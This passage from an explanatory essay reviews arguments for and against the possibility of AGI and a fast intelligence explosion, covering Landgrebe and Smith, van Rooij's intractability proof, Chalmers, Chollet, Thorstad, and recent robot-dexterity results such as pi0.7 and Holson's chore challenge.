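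They use "complex system" to mean a system that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, and has no fixed set of possible states. Its parts affect one another in ways that depend on context. The weather and all living things are complex systems.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base the formal part of the argument on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a process that isn't ergodic, borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters, is a repeated bet in which a player's money is equally likely to grow by 50% or shrink by 40% each round. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Someone who starts with $100 and wins 50 of 100 rounds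 ends up with about 52 cents, while the average over all players is about $13,000 because a few were extremely lucky.

AI developers train a network on past examples. The mathematical guarantee of good results on new cases assumes that they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this guarantee never holds, because people and their surroundings keep producing situations unlike those of the past.

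Landgrebe and Smith may well be right about the guarantee, but a system can work without one. People have no guarantee either, since they also learn from the past and then have to deal with a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond well to such situations without preparation, and as materialists they accept that the brain is a physical system. They therefore need to explain why no engineered system could do the same. Non-ergodicity isn't a sufficient reason, because Peters's bet is non-ergodic and a line of arithmetic describes it completely. They concede that real complex systems are harder to model than the bet, but for their argument to hold, some property other than non-ergodicity has to make modeling those systems impossible.

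Some critics answer Landgrebe and Smith with physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture, and that the simulation would need the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. That is a good answer to anyone who hopes to build AGI this way. They add that even an exact simulation would follow only one of the paths a brain might take, and so would not predict an open environment. But it wouldn't need to, because a simulated mind that took its own path would still be a mind.

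Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher who also worked at Buffalo, thinks Landgrebe and Smith ask for too much. To emulate a person, a program must go through the same internal steps, but to simulate one it only has to produce the same results, by any method. He argues that AGI needs only simulation, and only well enough to fall within the range of human ability. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) compare a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast. This helps Rapaport's case, because imperfect forecasts are still very useful.

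He also finds two meanings of "cannot" in the book. It can mean that nobody now knows a mathematical method for fully modeling complex systems, or that no such method can exist. The book's examples support the first meaning, but its conclusion depends on the second. A proof would have to assume that such a method exists and derive a contradiction, as Turing did when he showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Landgrebe and Smith instead cite the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

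Self-driving cars are a good test because, according to the book, they need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replied that they need only be as safe as human drivers. San Francisco's traffic must count as a complex system, and Waymo now carries paying passengers through it without any such proof, although its cars still occasionally need advice from people.

In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmark scores exaggerate what AI can do, because test questions leak into the training data. They also cite OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of 138 problems it checked in a popular programming benchmark were flawed. But some of those flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks don't show AGI to be impossible, but they predict that machines will fail on tests with secret,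 constantly renewed questions, because they can't cope with sequences of tokens that were missing from their training data. Taken literally, that reason is already false, since chatbots can answer long questions, and almost all of these are sequences that nobody has written before. If Landgrebe and Smith mean a deeper kind of novelty, they need to define it before anyone can test the prediction.

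The essay ends by claiming, much as Dreyfus did, that practical intelligence works unconsciously, so nobody could ever supply the data to train a machine in it. But a learner can produce its own data through practice, as AlphaZero did with chess.

### The proof that learning to be human is intractable

A team led by Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, published what they call a formal proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). They assume for the sake of argument that thinking is computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. They then argue that nobody can find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

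They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution of situations paired with what people do in them, and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A string of up to *n* binary digits describes each situation. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, that picks a humanlike behavior slightly more often than chance:

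Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, *Bₛ* is the set that people might display in situation *s*, and the vertical bars mean the number of behaviors in each set. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviors are humanlike, a random choice has a 1% chance of being humanlike, and *A* has to do a little better than that. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. The method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its probability of success meets the same condition.

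Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, the size of the input. When *n* is 100, a method that needs *n*² steps takes 10,000 steps, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 40 billion years at a trillion steps a second. The proof is meant to show that Ingenia's problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

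The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle gives examples that each pair a string of digits with a 0 or a 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts the 0 or 1 perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling which is true is intractable. But if Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true, and if it didn't, the second would be. So a fast method for her problem would solve an intractable one, and van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she cannot have such a method.

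"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that AGI is not inevitable in the foreseeable future, and that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations. It also argues that real engineers, whose data are messy, face a harder problem than Ingenia, the hypothetical engineer in its thought experiment.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof starts with a distribution of human behavior, but to solve every case of Perfect-vs-Chance, Ingenia's method has to learn from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Some of these are impossible to learn to predict, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random. Human behavior, by contrast, has a lot of structure. For example, a person's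 chess moves obey the rules of chess, which excludes most possible patterns. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which was already well known, but not that no fast method can learn to behave like a person.

Guerzhoy argues that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing human behavior with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With no other changes, the proof then implies that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks were already doing it well in 2012. The same kind of substitution would imply that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. He also rejects the claim that real engineers must have a harder problem than Ingenia's, because her method has to work on any such distribution and theirs doesn't.

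Guerzhoy doubts that the proof is easy to repair. Someone would have to define humanlike behavior mathematically, show that it is hard to learn, and account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. The convolutional networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a bias that suited photographs. Children learn to behave like people within twenty years, presumably because evolution gave them a helpful bias too. Nobody has proved that engineers can't find one that works as well.

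Van Rooij's team doesn't seem to have published a reply. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has emphasized that the proof covers only data that a computer can sample efficiently. Blanc, Koch and colleagues have proved that this restriction makes one learning problem tractable that otherwise needs exponentially many examples. Their result doesn't refute the van Rooij proof, which already includes the restriction. But the restriction doesn't answer Guerzhoy's objection either, because it still allows many distributions that have nothing to do with people.

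### What each argument would rule out

Even if Lucas were right, he would have ruled out only a machine that matches the human mind in every respect. A computer could do every job in the economy without being able to prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose's version would matter more in practice, because it places part of mathematical understanding beyond any computer. But it would not rule out a machine that used the quantum processes he thinks the brain uses.

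If someone repaired the intractability proof, it would show only that no method is guaranteed to learn to act like a person in a reasonable time. Engineers often succeed without such guarantees. Crew scheduling is NP-hard, for example, but airlines find good schedules because the cases that come up in practice are easier than the worst ones. The proof is also about behaving like a person, so it wouldn't apply to a machine that did an accountant's work in a way no accountant would. Van Rooij's team is right that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees.

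If computers could use only rules that people had written, Dreyfus's original argument would have ruled out any machine that does skilled human work. Landgrebe and Smith still claim to rule out every kind of AGI. Yet in a footnote to their 2026 essay, they call LLMs very effective at software engineering when people carefully review the output. They therefore accept that machines can do some skilled work under supervision, so their case against AGI depends on whether that supervision will always be necessary.

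## Whether self-improving AI would speed up or stall

Much of the work of improving AI is software engineering, and even Landgrebe and Smith accept that LLMs can do this under supervision. AI systems can therefore already help people build better AI. In recursive self-improvement, AI would itself do the research that produces better AI, and the improved AI would then do that research better. Kokotajlo's forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027 depends on this happening quickly, which someone who expects AGI soon can still doubt.

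### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument in numbered premises, so that a doubter can say which one is wrong. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

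1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to go ahead. The timing is loose, since "before long" can mean centuries and "soon after" can mean decades. Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

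He supports the first premise partly by noting that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan ought to manage it faster. For the second, he relies on extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Copying a human brain is not obviously extendible, because a more exact copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. They have since improved LLMs in both ways, which supports his view.

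The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that whenever a system's intelligence rises, its skill at designing other intelligent systems rises in proportion. Good assumed this without defending it. Chalmers admits that it could fail. For example, a 10% gain in one generation might lead to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains would compound to only about 21%, however many generations followed.

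Chalmers's main evidence that returns won't diminish like this is the example of Alan Turing. He says the gap between Turing's design ability and an average person's was fairly small, but it was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. He also points out that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It also works with programming ability, provided that better programmers can write programs that are even better at programming, and that other abilities improve along with it. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to continue.

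### A simple model of speeding up and slowing down

Suppose AI's capability doubles in two years, and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before. The table gives the total years needed.

| Doublings | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 20 | 227 |

When *r* is 1, growth is exponential, and capability is about a thousand times its starting level after 20 years. When *r* is 1.5, capability never stops growing, but the tenth doubling alone takes 77 years. When *r* is below 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total, which is the first doubling time divided by 1 − *r*. When *r* is 0.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would intervene before then, but perhaps only after an enormous increase in capability.

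Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, described the *r* = 0.5 case in a 1996 essay that he has since marked obsolete. He assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. If the researchers are programs running on those computers, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model has a first doubling in 7.5 months and reaches infinity at 18 months, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.58.

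It can be hard to tell from early data which case applies. If *r* is 0.9, the first three doublings take 5.4 years instead of 6, a difference that a small measurement error could hide. But ten doublings take 13 years instead of 20, and the total time stays below a fixed limit however many doublings follow.

Two things determine *r*. Later doublings usually require more research than earlier ones, because researchers make the easy improvements first. AI may also do research faster after each doubling. Let *m* be the factor by which the required research grows from one doubling to the next, and *s* the factor by which AI's research speed grows. Then *r* = *m*/*s*. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last and AI does research twice as fast after it, *r* is 0.75 and progress accelerates. So a skeptic has to show that the required research grows faster than AI's research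 speed.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes an early argument for a slowdown by Ramez Naam, who now criticizes METR's chart. If the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, then an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design only a mind about 70% as intelligent as itself, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41, or 70% of 2.

This calculation gives the AI less time than the people had. If the team does one unit of work a year, it needs four years to build a mind of intelligence 2. In four years, that AI does eight units of work, enough to build a mind of intelligence 2.8, which is smarter than itself. But Naam's assumption still implies a slowdown. Each doubling takes four times as much work as the last and the AI works only twice as fast, so *r* is 2.

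### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil's prediction that the singularity would arrive in 2045. Their article came out in MIT Technology Review the week of that year's Singularity Summit, according to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Brain science advances irregularly, and even a perfect brain scan would be little use to someone who didn't know how the brain's parts behave. Allen and Greaves thought building a mind from scratch was also far off, and that AI research wasn't advancing exponentially.

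They expected a "complexity brake" to slow all this work. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the brain's structure was "getting harder" to understand because closer study kept revealing more variation among neurons. In terms of the model, they were claiming that *m* is large.

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which he estimated at about 50 million bytes after compression. He argued that most of the brain's apparent complexity comes from repeating the same basic structures many times and from learning. This is a good reason to think the design is limited in size, but it doesn't show that anyone can find it quickly, because even a short program can be very hard to work out from its behavior.

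LLM developers got around the dispute by building something from scratch, which required little knowledge of the brain. AI Impacts had already noted that Allen and Greaves gave no measurements that could show whether progress would be too slow to meet a particular date.

The complexity brake could still slow AI that improves itself. Nobody fully understands how a large neural network works, so researchers usually have to train one to test an idea. Software can produce ideas quickly, but training takes chips, electricity and time.

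### Chollet on minds and civilizations

François Chollet created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, and later the ARC tests of reasoning. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", he argued that intelligence depends on the problem, the surroundings and the culture, and that people who expect an explosion mistakenly treat intelligence as something inside a single brain.

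Chollet began with a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when its results are averaged over every possible problem. He concluded that every intelligence is specialized, and that a human mind is specialized in being human. He added that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and few intellectual challenges, and that today's most intelligent people don't take over the world. In his view, no person could build a human-level AI alone, but civilization will, using books, computers and the work of many people. He therefore expected AI to become one more contributor to a process of self-improvement already thousands of years old.

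Yudkowsky replied point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He pointed out that the theorem covers every possible world, and in most of these the past doesn't help predict the future. But our world has patterns, and some methods can learn more kinds of pattern than others.

His example is a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule estimates the probability of heads on the next toss as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule learns any bias without knowing it in advance, and loses little accuracy if the coin is fair. But it cannot learn that a sequence strictly alternates between heads and tails, which a person notices at once. In this sense a person is a more general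 learner than the rule, and another system could be more general than a person. This convincingly answers Chollet's use of the theorem.

Yudkowsky was also right that the lives of very intelligent people don't show what a superhuman machine could do. Einstein's brain was about the same size as other people's and had the same basic design. Someone who studied only chimpanzees could similarly argue that no ape would ever build a rocket. This comparison shows that a much more intelligent system could be much more powerful, but not how soon one AI could build another.

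To argue that self-improving AI could advance quickly, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go in three days by playing against itself. It surpassed what people had learned over many generations. However, Go has fixed rules, and a computer can tell almost immediately who won. AI researchers don't have a comparable way to check whether a new design will work.

Yudkowsky allowed for some delay of this kind. He imagined AI researchers who worked a thousand times faster than normal and could use computers but couldn't run new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that they might make progress only 50 times as fast. If every doubling of the researchers' speed has the same proportional effect, each one makes research about 1.5 times as fast, so *s* is about 1.5. Progress would then accelerate only if *m* were below 1.5. But he offered 50 as an illustration, so it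 isn't evidence about the true value of *s*.

Chollet's best argument was that science advances at a linear pace even though the number of scientists grows exponentially and each generation uses earlier results. He made it in 2012, in *The Singularity is not coming*, and added in 2017 that physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as in the previous half-century. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science, but blamed human bureaucracy and expected a single AI to avoid the problem. He gave no evidence that bureaucracy was the main cause.

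### World output

Chollet also claimed that self-improving systems in practice grow linearly or along an S-curve. Yudkowsky answered that world GDP refutes this, since the world economy improves its own means of production and has grown exponentially.

Ten years earlier, Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had used the same quantity against Kurzweil. Norvig told the 2007 Singularity Summit that world output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6% a year for a century and showed no sign of acceleration, according to Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*. He added that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. (The figure of 1.6% looks like growth in output per person, since total output grew faster.)

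The two arguments are compatible. If output grows at a steady 1.6% a year, it doubles about every 44 years. This is exponential growth, with *r* equal to 1. It refutes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially, but it doesn't support a forecast of ever faster growth.

Kurzweil replied that he was mainly talking about information technology, and that GDP leaves out most improvements in quality. Bailey notes that an Apple II computer cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 dollars, while a far more powerful iMac cost $1,149 in 2007. This shows that GDP misses some growth, but steady measured growth would hide an acceleration only if the missed part made up an increasing share of the total.

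Norvig's evidence is stronger against Kurzweil's general claim about accelerating change than against Good's argument. During the century Norvig described, people did the research, and it takes decades to raise and educate a new researcher. But a company can copy an AI that does research as soon as it has the chips to run the copy.

### Thorstad on growth

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he asks why their intelligence should then grow very quickly through several orders of magnitude. He thinks the claim that it will is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence.

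One of his examples is the world's population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. For much of that period it grew exponentially or even faster. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to past growth and projected that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date they put in their paper's title. Growth then slowed, largely because people chose to have fewer children, and the population on that day was a little over 8 billion. A trend can therefore accelerate for a long time and still be a poor guide to what happens next.

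Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, just as the easiest fish in a pond are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 drug approvals in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

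His most relevant evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who measured research productivity in several fields. They found that it fell by a factor of eighteen in semiconductors between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put about eighteen times as much effort into research.

The eighteen-fold increase in research shows diminishing returns, but they were fairly mild for each doubling. Chips doubled in capacity about 21 or 22 times over those years, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the last, which makes *m* about 1.14. If AI did all the research and each doubling made it even 20% faster at the work, *r* would be about 0.95 and progress would accelerate.

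The figure for the whole American economy is much less favorable. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity there halved about every 13 years. Since the economy's productivity takes around 45 years to double, each doubling needs roughly ten times as much research as the last. At that rate, AI would have to become roughly ten times better at research with every doubling to prevent a slowdown. Nobody knows whether AI research is more like chip research or research in the economy as a whole.

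The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* describes a reply by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that growth can accelerate despite diminishing returns if the returns diminish slowly enough. An economy with machine workers can use its extra output to build more of them, so its growth isn't limited by how many researchers people can train. This counters the view that diminishing returns alone rule out an explosion, but Thorstad claims only that diminishing returns are one reason to doubt it.

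Bottlenecks are a stronger reason. If AI made nine-tenths of the work in a research project instantaneous, the project would still take a tenth as long as before. Thorstad applies this reasoning to the steps in an algorithm and to the factories and power stations that better hardware needs. As research approaches this speed limit, further improvements to AI accelerate it less and less, so *s* falls toward 1. Self-improvement could therefore speed up at first and then slow down.

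Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Whether the gains look linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to suggest a measure that shows exponential growth, and a year later METR published one, the time horizon. But it isn't a measure of intelligence as such, and developers were also using far more computing power.

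Thorstad's reply to Chalmers is more successful. Turing is an example from the beginning of computing, when there were many easy discoveries to make. Intelligence and design ability also differ, since other people at least as intelligent as Turing couldn't have designed a computer. Chalmers's argument needs returns to hold up through many generations of machines, which a single example can't show.

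But Thorstad sets his opponents a very high standard. If AI made research ten times as fast for three years and progress then returned to its old pace, AI would have compressed thirty years of research into three without reaching the superintelligence he doubts.

### Measurements of AI doing AI research

By 2026 there was some direct evidence, though most of it came from companies measuring themselves. Anthropic reported in September that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

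These two results are compatible. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI would have to eliminate half the work to double the speed. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

METR's heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic may have made the second result out of date, if Zvi is right that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. But even if it has, that wouldn't show that an explosion had begun, because an explosion requires each doubling of capability to take less time than the last. If better tools cut the doubling time from eight months to four, and it then stays at four, *r* is back to 1.

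OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction to complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI's systems still fail to finish most tasks of four to eight hours unaided, so the intern must need a good deal of help with tasks that take days.

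Naam's estimate that these systems are reliable only on research tasks that take about 15 minutes suggests even more caution. Unreliable work needs checking, and as long as people do the checking, the time they have for it limits how fast the research can go.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated in 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. If they are right, recent progress has depended on companies adding chips, money and people, and the recent shortening of METR's doubling time is not evidence that *r* has fallen below 1.

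The loops could become self-sustaining later. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, published a paper with scientists from AI laboratories. It cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would remove much of the delay caused by people, but its experiments would still have to wait for chips.

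## What robots could do by late 2026

A machine would need very good hands to do all economically valuable work, although AI that automates AI research needs chips rather than hands. Brooks predicted in early 2025 that the dexterity of robots in use would still be "pathetic" after 2036. Since then, robots have done several chores that an experienced roboticist had expected to require a sense of touch.

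### How a vision-language-action model works

Many of the leading robots now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. One example is π0.7, which the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how it works:

1. The model receives pictures from up to four cameras: one facing forward, one on each wrist and sometimes one facing backward. It also gets earlier frames taken a second apart, the positions of the robot's joints, and an instruction such as "peel vegetables".
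2. A network with about 4 billion weights, which Google had already trained on images and text, converts all this into an internal representation. Because of that earlier training, it can recognize a peeler before it has ever controlled a robot.
3. A smaller network with 860 million weights works out the next 50 movements. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in five passes until they form a plausible path.
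4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements while the model uses new pictures to plan the next 50. Most of the robots make 50 movements a second, so they follow each plan for half a second at most.

The random start keeps the network from averaging different ways of doing a task. If half the demonstrators grasp a cup from the left and half from the right, a network that predicts the average will reach for the middle. With a random start, the network produces one complete grasp or the other, depending on the random numbers.

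The model learns to predict the movements people make when they teleoperate robots. Physical Intelligence also trains it on first-person video of people, material from the web, and recordings of its robots working alone, including their failures. Staff score the quality of attempts from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes. When a robot later does a job, its instructions include "quality 5" and "no mistakes", so the model can learn from bad attempts without imitating them.

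Brooks has tentatively complained that developers teach robots to react, whereas people follow a plan with stages. The complaint doesn't fit this system well, because a version of the model can name the next stage, such as "pick up the peeler". Another network can then generate images of what the cameras should see when that stage is complete, updating them at least every four seconds. The main network searches for movements that lead from the current view to the one in the images.

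However, π0.7 receives no input from touch or force sensors. The joint positions may indirectly indicate force, since a gripper that stops before fully closing must have met something. All the robot arms in these tests also have parallel-jaw grippers.

### Holson's fifteen chores

In September 2025 Benjie Holson, whose list of teleoperation's weaknesses Brooks had quoted, published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, which challenged robot makers to complete 15 chores at three levels of difficulty. A general-purpose robot had to do each chore autonomously, in an uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson did. The table shows which company or institute first claimed to have done each chore, as of early 2026, plus one later claim.

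| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: nobody | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: nobody |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, in an easier form |
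| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: Robotera, April 2026 |
| Wet jobs | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off its own hand: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Physical Intelligence published its results in December. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits it with 11 of the 15 chores, a count that seems to include peeling an orange with a metal tool. The company did not count the orange, because the rules forbid tools. It also made the key task easier by letting the robot pick up the key from a table. Holson had wanted to drop a key ring into the gripper and have the robot turn the right key into position without putting the ring down. The dress shirt was impossible because the gripper was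 too wide to fit inside a sleeve.

A robot that succeeds on video may still fail often. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company's robots succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through the tasks, on average. If each attempt were independent, a robot with a 52% chance of finishing each chore would finish three in a row about 14% of the time. The company says it had not tried to maximize the success rate.

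Most of the chores took less than nine hours of new training data each, because the model had already learned from a wide range of other robot tasks. When the company gave the same new data to a model without that experience, it completed none of the chores and averaged 9% progress. This supports the idea that general skill at handling objects can carry over from one task to another, as general knowledge does in an LLM.

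Holson had expected the hardest chores to take a year or a year and a half. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what a robot could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had assumed that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would need force sensors, but Physical Intelligence used none. A camera on the wrist is close enough to show the rubber on the fingers bending and the knife squashing the bread, and the network can estimate the force from those images.

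This weakens Brooks's claim that cameras record the wrong data. A camera beside a robot's soft rubber fingertips can show how hard they grip even a steel bolt, because the rubber changes shape. Brooks's objection still applies to ordinary video of people, whose hands have no cameras so close to the point of contact. Physical Intelligence relied mainly on teleoperated robots for these chores, so its success doesn't show that a robot could have learned them by watching people. A wrist camera also doesn't help much with Brooks's example of finding the right object inside a bag. When Scientific American asked how robots could find keys in a pocket without touch, Holson said nobody knows yet.

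The other gold-medal claim comes from Robotera, a Chinese company. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*, which translates the company's name as Star Motion Era, reports that Robotera's robot peeled an orange without tools in 1 minute 47 seconds. Physical Intelligence's robot had used a tool and taken 2 minutes 46 seconds. Robotera also reported that its robot turned a key in 49 seconds, compared with 66 seconds for Physical Intelligence's. These times are for successful attempts, and the report does not give the failure rate.

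After robots had done most of his first set of chores, Holson set 15 harder ones in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. They include separating an egg yolk from the white, turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it, and sorting a hand of five playing cards without showing them to an opponent. A robot is allowed 46 minutes to put on a duvet cover. Some readers had complained that robots in the first round waved a sponge about without cleaning much, so he added a large ketchup spill that a robot must clean up without leaving any residue. He thought robots had reached "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer".

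### New rooms and new robots

A robot that can fold a shirt on one table may fail when somebody moves the table or changes the lighting. Holson considers this a major remaining obstacle. He estimates that each step toward working in more varied conditions takes about ten times as much data. At that rate, a chore that takes nine hours of demonstrations would take 90 hours after one step and 900 after two.

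π0.7 may have reduced that cost. Ai and colleagues tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, with instructions of three to six steps, and it did much better than the company's earlier models. They also gave it instructions that went against its habits. The training data always showed robots putting trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate tub, but π0.7 could often do the reverse when they asked.

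In the most surprising test, π0.7 controlled a pair of industrial arms that were longer and much heavier than those in most of its training data. The data included no examples of this type of robot folding laundry, and the arms' shape and position meant that π0.7 couldn't simply copy the movements of the smaller robots. It still folded T-shirts about as well as expert operators did when they first tried to teleoperate the arms.

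A person can also talk π0.7 through an unfamiliar task, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer. Researchers can then train the planning part of the system on those spoken instructions so that the robot does the task alone. Nobody has to move the robot's arms through the task hundreds of times. The low-level skills still come from earlier demonstrations, so coaching couldn't teach the robot a kind of grip it has never used.

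Physical Intelligence designed and ran all these tests, and compared π0.7 mostly with its own models. Ai and colleagues admit that because the training data is so large and varied, it is hard to tell how new a test instruction is. In October 2026 the company began letting outside developers adapt its models to their own robots, which should produce more independent evidence.

Google DeepMind has built a similar system, Gemini Robotics. In 2025, DeepMind reported that a version with extra training on six long, dexterous tasks, including folding an origami fox, succeeded 79% of the time on average. That is higher than the success rate on Holson's chores, but the tasks were different and DeepMind used thousands of demonstrations for each task.

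### Touch sensors

Figure, one of the two companies whose plan to learn from video Brooks criticized, has since added touch sensors and palm cameras to its humanoid. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, a newsletter from early 2026, quotes the company's account of a four-minute task in which the robot walked around a room and handled objects without human control, making 61 separate movements. Figure credited the touch sensors and cameras with making the more dexterous movements possible. It did not give a success rate in that summary. Its choice of sensors suggests that it agrees with Brooks that ordinary cameras are not enough.

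Touch also helped in a controlled comparison. ForceVLA, a research system from 2025, adds readings of the forces on a robot's arm to a VLA. On tasks that depend on contact, such as inserting a plug, its average success rate was about 23 percentage points higher than that of similar models built on Physical Intelligence's first system. But its sensor measures the total force on the arm, so unlike human skin, it can't detect which fingertip is touching an object or whether the object has begun to slip.

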